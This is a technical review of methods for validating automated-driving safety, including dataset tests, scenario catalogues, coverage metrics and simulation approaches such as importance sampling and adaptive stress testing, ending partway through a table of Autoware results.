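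General knowledge does not guarantee driving skill either. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four general-purpose models steer a real Toyota Corolla around traffic cones in a car park at low speed. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had up to three attempts each, and none got past halfway. Finishing at all is impressive for a model without a dedicated driving system, but a course of cones hardly tests knowledge of rare objects.

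Seo and Joa tested whether written reasoning helps Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, by varying how strongly the reasoning influenced the path the model chose. In open-loop tests, which replay recorded drives, removing the reasoning brought the planned paths about 3% closer to the recorded ones. In closed-loop simulation, however, the car had 21 at-fault collisions in 300 scenes without the reasoning, compared with 13 when the reasoning had its normal strength. A developer who ran only the open-loop tests would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion. Adjusting the reasoning's influence from step to step reduced the collisions to 7. Each version drove each scene only once, so some of these differences may be luck.

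The reasoning can also be wrong. In one scene it included a lane change that the road did not allow, and the unadjusted model followed it. So a carmaker that relies on pretraining to cover gaps in its recordings would still have to test the finished system in the situations those recordings lack.

### What a safety argument can take from a dataset test

These experiments suit the part of ISO 21448 that covers identifying triggering conditions. Wang and colleagues traced an unexplained loss of accuracy to a specific condition, vehicles longer than those in the training data, and the test scenes for it already exist. A carmaker can do the same before entering a second city by labelling a modest number of local scenes, comparing the results with those from the home city, and looking for what the failures have in common. For the comparison to be valid, the home scenes must come from streets that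 the training drives never used.

The scores cannot serve as a validation target for harm, despite names such as "collision rate". When Poh and colleagues gave SparseDrive separate districts for training and testing on nuScenes, its collision rate, the share of plans predicted to end in a collision, rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. If a car made two plans a second and every predicted collision were real, the lower figure would mean a crash every ten minutes and the higher one a crash every minute. A real car replaces most plans before completing them, so it would avoid many of these collisions, but it could also drift into others that a replay never contains. The true rate might therefore be far lower than the score in ordinary traffic and higher in some unusual situations.

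To turn such results into a rate of harm, a carmaker would need to know, among other things, how often each condition occurs on the roads where its cars drive. Waymo's figure of one mile in 3,000 is a start, but it covers only scenes that the company's filters and reviewers recognised as unusual.

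## Scenario catalogues and measures of coverage

A scenario catalogue lists the traffic situations that an automated car must handle, so that a carmaker can calculate what percentage of them it has tested. Unlike a dataset, it can include situations that nobody has recorded. The value of the percentage depends on how people compiled the list and what they left out.

### Where the scenarios come from

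Experts can write a scenario catalogue from their knowledge of roads and driving. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 behaviours that an automated vehicle needs, such as changing lane on a motorway or docking at a freight depot. Combining each behaviour with ranges of road, traffic and weather conditions produces a family of scenarios. The three engineers, who work for the self-driving truck company Torc, call their list illustrative and incomplete.

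In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue that experts often describe the ODD incompletely too, partly because its conditions depend on one another in complex ways. They compute the ODD from recorded data instead. For the pedestrian detector trained in a city without snow, their method would leave snow out of the ODD, which would at least document the gap. They tested the method on artificial data and an aviation problem, not on cars.

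Crash databases add events known to cause harm. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review, lists German, Chinese, Korean and American collections among researchers' sources, and notes that studies based on crash records do not explicitly discuss coverage. These records also show human failures, such as driving while tired or drunk. Drivers seldom mistake a pedestrian in a pale coat for a snowbank, as a learned detector might, so a catalogue built only from human crashes would omit many of the errors specific to such detectors.

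Recorded traffic provides examples of ordinary situations and shows how often they occur. PEGASUS (2019), a German research project on testing automated motorway driving, developed a process in which software sorts recordings by scenario type and stores the range of values each parameter takes. Engineers then vary those values in simulation and on a test track.

None of these sources is designed to find triggering conditions, which require a more systematic search. Zendel (2023), in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, divides a perception system and its surroundings into parts, lists each part's parameters and combines every parameter with a set of guide words. The analyst then works out what each combination could mean and what harm could follow. For example, "less" applied to an object's surface contrast might suggest the pale coat in front of snow. This makes analysts consider cases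 they would not think of from experience, though they still have to choose the parameters. *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (2024) argues that those parameters should include an object's surroundings, which established tests do not address adequately.

DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), guidance from the French transport ministry, recommends keeping every generated scenario in the later risk analysis, even those the analysts label implausible. That seems wise, because if a scenario is deleted, readers can't tell whether the analysts rejected it or never thought of it.

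### One cut-in, from words to test values

Form's presentation of PEGASUS describes the project's example system, a level 3 "highway chauffeur" that drives at up to 130 km/h. PEGASUS describes such a system's surroundings in six layers. The table follows the recent version of this model used in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024), with an invented example of a car cutting in.

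| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance | Straight motorway with three lanes |
| 2 | Roadside structures | Noise barrier on the right |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | No roadworks |
| 4 | Moving objects | A car pulls in from the next lane |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Light rain at dusk |
| 6 | Digital information | Up-to-date map, no traffic warnings |

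The layers work as a checklist, since an empty row shows that someone forgot to specify something, but the author still has to decide what to put in each row.

Hungar (2018), in *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing*, uses a cut-in to show how a description in words becomes a set of tests. The functional scenario might read, "A slower car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car." For the logical scenario, say the automated car travels at 80 to 130 km/h, the other car is 0 to 50 km/h slower, the gap is 5 to 60 metres, the lane change takes 2 to 6 seconds, and the road is dry or wet. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of an industry standard for describing scenarios, lets engineers choose values from such ranges in fixed steps, from a probability distribution or at random. Steps of 10 km/h, 5 metres and 1 second give 4,320 concrete scenarios.

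These differ enormously in difficulty. If the other car holds its speed and the automated car starts braking after t seconds, avoiding a collision takes a deceleration of

a = v² / (2(g − vt))

where v is the difference in speed and g is the gap. With a difference of 30 km/h, a gap of 20 metres and a delay of half a second, this is 2.2 m/s², which is moderate braking. With a difference of 40 km/h and a gap of 10 metres, it is 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road.

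A catalogue therefore needs limits. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the car to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The formula helps determine which collisions are preventable. For foreseeability, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that fits a distribution to recorded values and keeps the range containing 99% of them. If a carmaker did this separately for four independent parameters, about 4% of real cut-ins would fall outside at least one range. Some of these would be harmless, such as cut-ins with very long gaps, but they would also include the cut-ins with the shortest gaps.

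### An argument that the list is complete

A scenario catalogue can omit situations even when every scenario in it has been tested. A car could pass all 4,320 tests without ever encountering another vehicle that cuts in while a mattress slides off its roof.

Writers on driving scenarios use "completeness" in different ways. De Gelder and colleagues apply it mainly to single scenarios, which are incomplete if, say, a vehicle's speed is missing. Glasmacher and colleagues apply it to the whole list of scenarios and treat it as a yes-or-no property. They call a list complete if it "adequately" captures all relevant driving situations but, as de Gelder and colleagues point out, they do not define "adequately".

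Completeness in this sense is hard to measure, so Glasmacher and colleagues argue for it instead. They use goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim down into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. The argument runs as follows:

1. The top claim is that the list is complete for a stated use, ODD and system.
2. Any drive consists of stretches such as intersections, roundabouts and straight roads. A scenario starts when the car enters a stretch and ends when it leaves, so no part of the drive is left over.
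3. The six layers can describe everything within a stretch, so each layer gets its own claim.
4. For moving objects, every situation consists of "base scenarios", each involving the car and one other road user, or of combinations of these. An ontology, which is a formal scheme of concepts and their relations, generates the base scenarios from general properties of traffic.
5. Every claim has a counter-hypothesis, such as "the base scenarios are incompletely defined". If evidence refutes it, the claim stands. If evidence confirms it, the list or the reasoning needs repair.
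6. Regulators, engineers, customers and others can raise further concerns, which go through the same procedure.

Evidence that a list of scenarios is complete can come from reasoning or from data. For example, if a car has only radar, which cannot detect colour, the list can leave out the colours of other vehicles. Glasmacher and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning cannot reveal scenarios nobody foresaw, so they also checked their base scenarios against inD, a set of 13,499 paths of road users at four German intersections. Their software found 59,253 base scenarios, with at least one in every second of the recordings.

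This result is more informative because the list has no catch-all category. Glasmacher and colleagues required a positive definition for each type, since a category such as "non-vehicle" would include anything unknown. Still, the sample covers only four intersections, and the researchers describe the data as far from complete for any reasonable ODD.

They also assumed a system that reacts only to the movements of other road users, and they left out perception. A child on a sledge and an adult on foot therefore count as the same scenario if they follow the same path at the same speed. This is reasonable when testing a planner that receives a correct list of objects, but it ignores the differences in appearance that matter when testing the pedestrian detector.

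### How a dataset reached 100%

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, measured coverage on highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the automated car, searched for ten categories of scenario, and found 102,308 cases of following a car at steady speed, 2,992 cut-ins and 819 merges into an occupied lane.

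One of their measures checks whether each of 18 tags, such as "truck" or "slower vehicle", occurs at least n times in each of the ten categories, with partial credit for smaller numbers. At n = 10, coverage was 100%. At n = 100, their published counts give about 97%. The shortfall shows which data to collect next. For example, only 12 of the 2,156 lane changes in front of another vehicle also had a nearby vehicle moving to the right.

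Another measure is the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no surrounding vehicle matched any of the ten descriptions, or there was no other vehicle. Adding one category, "no leading vehicle", raised the figure to 100% without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues warn that very broad categories, such as "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would also give 100%. Scenarios detected by mistake raise the figure too.

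A low coverage score can be more useful than a high one because it can reveal a missing scenario. In a count of vehicles instead of time, every vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane had a main role in some scenario. Within 15 metres, some vehicles did not, because in a traffic jam the car in front of the leading car can be that close. A scenario worth adding is therefore one in which the leading car blocks the view of a stopped car ahead of it.

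In their 2025 review, de Gelder and colleagues cite an influential proposal that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. Such a measure is convenient for deciding when to stop testing. But reaching 100% in practice requires somebody to first define everything that needs to be covered, and that definition is the part most likely to be wrong.

Some coverage measures account for scenarios that have not been recorded. One treats each recorded scenario as covering a small region of the parameter space around it, then extrapolates how large the combined region would become with more data. This measure reaches 100% only with infinite data. It does not solve the problem of unseen scenarios, because the extrapolation depends on an assumed curve and includes only the chosen parameters.

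### Weighting tests by how often their conditions occur

A plain count treats a common cut-in and a bizarre one alike. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, weight each test by how often its conditions occur in traffic. Each test value represents an interval from a to b, and its weight is the probability that the real value lies there:

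w = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

where f is the distribution of the parameter on real roads. If 30% of cut-ins have a gap of 15 to 25 metres, a test at 20 metres has a weight of 30%. For independent parameters the weights multiply, and the weights of the concrete scenarios add up to the coverage of the logical scenario.

On its own, this would let a developer report 100% coverage after one test at 20 metres, by declaring that the test represents every gap. Weissensteiner and Stettinger therefore also limit the variance within each interval, which keeps real values close to the one tested. A clustering algorithm chooses test values that keep this variance small. In two scenarios at a recorded intersection, using the real distributions instead of treating all values as equally likely reduced the number of tests needed for the same variance by 83% and 76%.

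They suggest 99.73% as a possible coverage threshold, the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of its mean. The counts from highD imply roughly one cut-in every 13 kilometres, so a car would meet an untested cut-in about once every 5,000 kilometres. Very short gaps are rare, so they may well be among the untested cases. Weighting by exposure concentrates tests on common driving situations, which are not necessarily the ones that lead to crashes.

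The French DGITM guidance offers a partial remedy by combining scenarios weighted by frequency with specific ones that the car must handle however rare they are. It also suggests looking separately at groups such as people with reduced mobility, whose risks could be hidden by an average.

### Ten factors with five values each

Combinations of conditions are harder to cover than single conditions. Suppose a developer describes pedestrian encounters by ten factors, such as clothing, light, snowfall and distance, each with five values. This gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, which would take more than 18 years to run at one test a minute.

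Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from different factors occur together in at least one test. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for 1,125 in all. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 25 tests are necessary. Known constructions achieve this coverage with 45 tests.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests, but it can miss failures that require three or more conditions at once. Suppose that the detector fails only when a pale coat, falling snow and a low sun coincide. Ten factors with five values each have 15,000 three-way combinations, and 45 tests can include at most 5,400 of them, or 36%. A detector with this weakness can therefore pass, even though the tests include every pair of these conditions. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 125 tests, which is still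 manageable, but the minimum rises fivefold with each further factor that a failure requires.

Pairwise testing comes from conventional software, where one or two factors are enough to cause most failures. There is less reason to expect this of a neural network, whose output depends on the whole image. The method also reduces a continuous quantity, such as distance, to five values.

*Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) estimated how many scenarios would be equivalent to the distance required by a statistical road test, and how many a developer could simulate. The required number was about ten times the feasible one. Computing has become cheaper since then, but that does not solve the shortage of representative catalogues and adequate sensor models that the paper also mentions.

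### Traffic scenes as graphs

According to Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), coverage arguments usually consider one, two or three factors at a time. Their paper, *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, instead represents a whole traffic scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and each link records that one road user is ahead of, behind or beside another, or travelling in the opposite direction. A computer can then search any scene for a smaller pattern, however many other vehicles are present.

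They defined 18 such patterns by hand and looked for them in 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2 and 2,050 artificial scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes, so more than a third of the road users fit no listed pattern. Comparing the real and artificial scenes also showed gaps in the artificial traffic.

| Pattern | Share of Argoverse 2 scenes | Share of CARLA scenes |
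|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Leading vehicle leaves the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

A developer who tested only in these artificial scenes would seldom see a leading car move aside at an intersection, perhaps revealing a stopped vehicle. This gap comes from how Mühlenstädt and Bause generated their traffic, partly at random, and not from a limit of the simulator. They also report large gaps for combinations such as "following and overtaking", but overtaking is not among their 18 patterns, so it is unclear what they counted.

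To avoid relying on hand-written patterns, they trained a neural network to turn each graph into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. Real scenes with no artificial scene nearby would then indicate a gap, which could reveal combinations that nobody had named. However, the graphs record each road user's position, speed and type but not appearance, so two scenes can match perfectly even if the detector finds the pedestrian in only one of them.

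### What ISO 34502 and ISO 34505 ask for

Two standards help to organize some of this variety. ISO 34502 sets out a process for evaluating safety with scenarios on motorways and similar roads. According to de Gelder and colleagues, it emphasizes categories based on risk and on the functions of the driving system, such as perception, planning and control. For a cut-in, this means considering the other car's path and also conditions that might hide the car from the sensors or make the road too slippery for braking.

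ISO 34505 covers how to turn scenarios into test cases for systems at level 3 and above. A test case needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform such as a simulator or test track, and an expected result. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, the document gives criteria for evaluating test cases, including how frequent, critical and complex their scenarios are, and also addresses how well the tests cover the requirements and the operational domain. The scope gives no percentage of coverage that would count as enough, so the developer still has to justify one.

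### From coverage to safety

If a carmaker reports 100% coverage and a pass in every test, it can conclude that the car is safe only by assuming that each result also holds for all similar untested situations. Statistics alone give little support for this assumption. By the zero-failure rule, a single pass is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 95% in those situations.

The assumption therefore has to come from knowledge of how the system behaves. Physics provides some of this knowledge for braking. If a car with a simple braking rule stops in time for a gap of 20 metres, it should also do so for a gap of 25 metres under the same conditions. There is no such guarantee for a learned detector, which may find a pedestrian at 20 and 30 metres but miss the same person at 25, where a lamp post lines up with the person's outline.

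Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*, examined this step from continuous ranges to separate test values. They found that some ways of choosing the values cannot support a safety argument. Weissensteiner and Stettinger acknowledge this finding but object that the experiments dealt only with perception. The finding still matters for a carmaker that uses a learned detector, because detection is part of perception.

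Testing parameters in finer steps does not help if a relevant parameter is missing from the catalogue. If the catalogue omits clothing colour, the developer can test every combination of speed, distance and light without ever testing with someone in a pale coat. Variance and coverage would still look excellent, because they describe only the parameters in the catalogue.

Even a long list of parameters describes an image only loosely. Ten values may define a scenario, but a camera image contains millions, and a network can react to any of them. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) notes that changes in visual appearance can shift the data away from the training set without leaving the ODD. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) describes an extreme case, adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that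 mislead driving perception systems. These patches show that a detail no scenario author would write down can change the result, but because attackers design them deliberately, they are poor evidence of how often ordinary images mislead a network.

Some researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the network by calculating the share of its artificial neurons that the tests activate. The idea comes from conventional software testing, where testers count the lines of code that have run. But activating a neuron does not show that the network's answer would be right for the next image, and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) reports that several studies have questioned whether this measure helps in testing networks.

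### Can field data fill the gaps?

Defenders of catalogues can reply that the list need not be complete at release, because cars on the road will keep adding to it. Glasmacher and colleagues themselves say that a completeness argument holds only for the knowledge available at the time, and that new findings or new types of road user require updates. ISO 21448 also requires monitoring in the field.

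This works well for situations that are fairly common and easy to notice. If a new kind of electric scooter causes repeated hard braking, engineers will soon have recordings and can add it to the catalogue. It works less well when the car doesn't detect the hazard. If a car happens to pass a metre from a child on a sledge without detecting the child, it may record no emergency braking or takeover, so the catalogue stays the same.

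Engineers can also misidentify the cause of a failure when they add it to the catalogue. They might enter "child on a sledge" when the detector failed because the shape was low and dark against grey slush. The retrained car could then pass every sledge test and still miss a person who has fallen over. If dangerous situations are spread over as many rare types as in Koopman's example, even a thousand new entries would barely change the risk.

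Updates to the catalogue also come too late for the original decision to release the car, but how often it needed updating during earlier test drives is useful evidence. A falling rate of new entries supports a claim of completeness better than any coverage percentage. Like Koopman's surprise rate, though, it depends on people looking for scenarios the catalogue lacks. They could, for instance, check random stretches of recording by hand, including those in which the car reported nothing unusual.

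## Simulation tests that search for failures and estimate their rate

In simulation, engineers can test situations that nobody has catalogued and crash the car repeatedly without hurting anyone. Some simulation tests look for a failure so that engineers can fix its cause. Others estimate how often the car would fail on real roads, the rate that an acceptance criterion limits. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, an introduction to these methods, also lists the intermediate goal of finding the most likely failure.

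Finding a failure in simulation does not show how often it would happen on the road. If a search program makes a simulated car hit a pedestrian, the same crash might happen once every 10,000 kilometres of real driving or once every 10 billion. A program may crash the car in 90% of its runs because it is good at finding the situations that cause crashes, even if those situations are rare on the road.

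### Why random simulation is slow

The direct way to estimate a rate is to draw situations at random, as often as they occur on the road, and count the failures. If the car fails with probability p and the engineer simulates n situations, the typical error of the estimate, as a share of p, is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 million simulation runs, which will contain about 100 failures. If each run takes ten seconds, a thousand computers need 12 days to complete them. A large company could afford that for an important release. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure probability. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the same computers would need 32 years.

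### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. Let I(x) be 1 if the car fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. The failure probability on the road is then

p = Σ I(x) f(x) = Σ I(x) × [f(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

The second form is an average over situations drawn from q. The engineer can therefore sample from q, weight each failure by f(x)/q(x), add up the weights, and divide by the number of runs. On average this gives exactly p, as long as q gives some chance to every situation in which the car can fail.

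Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves another driver cutting in hard, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those. Its crash probability is then one in a million per encounter. The engineer makes the other driver cut in hard in half of all runs, so each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there will be about 100 crashes, with a total weight of 0.02. Dividing by 20,000 gives one in a million again, with the same 10% error as before and 5,000 times fewer runs.

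The ideal q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as on the road, and a single run would then give the exact answer. But constructing it would require knowing every failure and their total probability p in advance, so practical methods can only approximate it.

### How the estimate can come out too low

Suppose the car also fails to detect people on sledges, and the engineer does not know this. The failure causes another three crashes per million encounters, which brings the true crash probability to four in a million. The test draws ordinary traffic, including the sledges, in only half of its runs, so the expected number of sledge crashes in 20,000 runs is 0.03.

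The test therefore has a 97% chance of containing no sledge crash, in which case the engineer reports about one in a million, a quarter of the true figure. This estimate looks precise because its calculated error is still about 10%. In the remaining 3% of cases, a sledge crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 101 in a million, about 25 times the true figure. The average over many repetitions would be correct, but the engineer runs the test only once.

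Arief and colleagues proved that this can happen even in a very simple problem. There, the system fails if a normally distributed disturbance is either very high or very low, but the test draws its values from around the high threshold. With any realistic number of runs, the estimate approaches the probability of the high failures alone, while its apparent error remains acceptable.

Some methods adjust q during the test, starting with less severe events and moving gradually towards failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that estimates from these methods become less stable when the failures lie in several separate regions. A car that fails on both hard cut-ins and sledges is an example.

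Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit on the failure rate instead. They train a network to draw a boundary wide enough to contain every failure, then estimate the probability that a situation falls inside it. If the network is poor, the limit is loose but still valid. This is guaranteed only if making a disturbance stronger never turns a failure into a success. That assumption is reasonable for braking, where a shorter gap is always harder to handle, but not for a learned detector.

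Subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million probability is the product of six one-in-ten probabilities. The engineer runs a batch of simulations, keeps the tenth that came closest to a crash, varies those to produce a new batch, and repeats. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability with a 10% error would take about 32,000 runs if they were all independent, but it takes more because each batch is derived from the last. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing automated driving, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many parameters. Like extreme value analysis, the method also depends on near misses, so it can overlook a failure that comes without warning.

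### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Its developers first used it on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars. A learning program controls everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random, such as how pedestrians move and how large the sensor errors are. It improves by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions and gradually favours those that earn higher numerical rewards.

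The reward favours the most likely sequence of events that ends in a collision. At every time step, the program loses points according to how far its action departs from what the engineers expect of a pedestrian or sensor. It loses another 10,000 points if the run ends without a collision, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

Koren and colleagues had a simulated car approach a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour, with one or two pedestrians starting from different positions. The car followed a simple rule that ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. Their search program found collisions in all three set-ups within about a million simulation steps. An older search method needed about two million steps in the easiest set-up and 1.6 billion in the hardest.

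In one set-up, the pedestrian walked from the kerb into the car's path, which left the car very little time to react. An obvious repair would be to have the car look for people before they reach the road. A search can help engineers find such repairs, although here the researchers already knew about the weakness. Which failure is "most likely" also depends on how pedestrians are assumed to behave. In this model they walked straight on with small random changes, regardless of the approaching car.

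### A search applied to a commercial truck

Researchers have mostly tried such searches on simple driving software that crashes easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests two search methods on the planner of Torc's self-driving truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. One method is adaptive stress testing. The other trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce error sequences that bring the vehicles closer and closer together.

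| Method | Runs | Runs with a crash | Computing cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | No crash found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Only the random runs can be used to estimate the failure rate. By the zero-failure rule, 2,000 runs without a crash mean the failure probability is below 0.15% at 95% confidence, for this cut-in and these assumed errors. The other percentages describe the search programs. In preliminary trials, changing the learning rate of adaptive stress testing changed the share of crashes from 96% to 3%, although the truck's software stayed the same.

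Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same crash repeatedly. The diffusion model found more varied crashes, and they required errors that were much more likely to occur. Avoiding four of its nine crashes would have required braking harder than the truck can, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

They also looked for what the failures had in common, using principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. The crashes found by adaptive stress testing fell into three groups, and errors in the car's distance ahead mattered more than errors in its sideways position. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in five metres closer or farther away, the trained program still caused a crash in all 200 runs. This suggests that the crashes came from a general weakness rather than a coincidence of exact positions.

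The assumed errors are normally distributed around the car's true position. At 50 metres, the error along the road has a standard deviation of two metres. Warner and colleagues treat this as a limit the sensors must meet, and argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe as the simulated one. The argument works for small measurement errors but does not cover a detector that fails to report the car at all, because the simulated truck always detects the car.

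### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to estimate a car's crash rate. They left the tested car unchanged and trained a network to decide when surrounding vehicles should make dangerous manoeuvres. They then used importance sampling to correct the crash rate for these added manoeuvres.

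This correction is difficult for long drives because a drive's weight is the product of the weights of all its time steps. If a drive has 1,000 steps and each weight differs from 1 by 1%, the product could be anything from 0.00004 to 21,000. A few drives with very large weights would then dominate the estimate. To avoid this, testers can let traffic behave naturally at nearly every step, which gives those steps a weight of exactly 1, and intervene only at critical moments.

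Dense reinforcement learning deletes the uneventful steps from the training data and joins the critical ones together, so the network learns only from critical moments. This is a way around the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng describe. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the news service of the university where the method was developed, test vehicles then encounter a greater number of rare events in less time.

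For the physical tests, the group drove a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track and an urban track. Augmented reality added virtual traffic to the empty roads. Testing was reportedly 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in natural traffic.

That speed-up depends on how rarely the car crashes, because there is little to gain if failures are common. It also depends on recognising critical moments. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group's current system does this. For each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, the system multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would cause a crash. It then makes the most threatening vehicle more likely to choose the manoeuvres with the highest products.

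But the program calculates the crash probability as if a typical human were driving the tested car, so it can miss moments that are dangerous only for a machine. If the car brakes for a plastic bag, or ignores a sledge that any person would notice, the program doesn't make the situation more common. These failures then appear about as rarely as in ordinary simulation, and the estimate can come out too low in the way that Arief and colleagues describe.

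### Crashes that the tested car should have avoided

In two of the three crosswalk set-ups, Koren and colleagues' program found collisions in which the pedestrian turned towards the car. They concede that these collisions don't show the designer what to improve. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, therefore changed the reward. Their program got full credit only for collisions in which the car had broken formal rules on safe distances and braking. The car had been blameless in most collisions under the old reward, but under the new one it behaved improperly in all of them, usually for more than a quarter of the run. They also added a separate reward for collisions unlike earlier ones, to stop the program from repeating itself.

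*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes CARS, a scenario generator built on a similar idea. At every step, CARS picks the vehicle best placed to create a conflict and steers it with a diffusion model. Xiao and colleagues attribute a collision to the tested car if a "careful and competent driver" would have avoided it. This standard comes from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, and they mainly represent it with a mathematical model of how such a driver brakes.

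On nuScenes, that driver would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions CARS generated, about twice the share for the best competing generator. CARS was designed to produce collisions that this driver could avoid, so it is useful to check the result against other standards. A Japanese driver model would have avoided 79.7% of the collisions, and a driver following the formal safety rules that Corso and colleagues used would have avoided 97.1%. All three drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions. The result barely changed when Xiao and colleagues tested two other planners instead.

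Without retraining, the share fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts in the rounD dataset. Xiao and colleagues note that a driver model based on braking has fewer ways to resolve a conflict on a curve. Steering might therefore have prevented some of the collisions counted as unavoidable there.

Excluding crashes in which the tested car was not at fault makes a search for failures more useful but would distort an estimate of risk. Those crashes still injure people, and the car may often put itself where others hit it. Human crash rates also include collisions in which the other driver was at fault, so a fair comparison has to count them for the automated car too.

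### Scenarios written by language models

All these programs vary quantities that an engineer has chosen, such as speeds, positions and sensor errors. They cannot add a child on a sledge unless someone has already put one in the simulator. A language model is trained on text that mentions sledges and costume parades, so it can suggest objects and events that the engineer left out.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, built such a system to run on a laptop. One language model reads the safety requirements and descriptions of the system under test and its surroundings, then writes a scenario as structured text. A second model criticises the scenario, and the first revises it. A simulator runs the result and measures, for example, how close the system under test came to an obstacle. The program then writes either a variation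 on a scenario that caused trouble or a new one. It also groups the scenarios to identify what triggered the failures, which links the results to the triggering conditions of ISO 21448.

Hodge and colleagues report that the system found more edge cases and hazards than standard ways of generating scenarios did. They designed it for autonomous systems in general, and its scenarios consist of obstacles, waypoints and goals, so the results may not apply to road traffic.

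Nobody knows how often a scenario invented by a language model occurs on the road, f(x), or how likely the model was to write it, q(x). Engineers need both to calculate the scenario's weight, so they cannot estimate a failure rate from these scenarios, however many failures they find. The scenarios can still improve an estimate indirectly. If a language model suggests sledges, for example, engineers can look for data on how common sledges are and include them more often in an importance-sampling test.

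### The two-part assessment of October 2026

The Michigan group's latest assessment combines a test of known situations with an estimate of the crash rate. An outside organisation could run it without access to the car's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the latest version of Autoware, mostly in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town.

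The first part resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, each with 33 to 99 test cases at several levels of difficulty. For a cut-in, the difficulty depends on how hard the car must brake, and the test leaves out cases that would require harder braking than human drivers managed in recorded traffic. The car attempts every case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. The table shows the results for five of the skills.

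| Situation | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 0% | Pass |
| Person crosses at a crosswalk | 0% | Pass |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 2.6% | Fail |
| Oncoming car strays into the lane | 71.2% | Fail |
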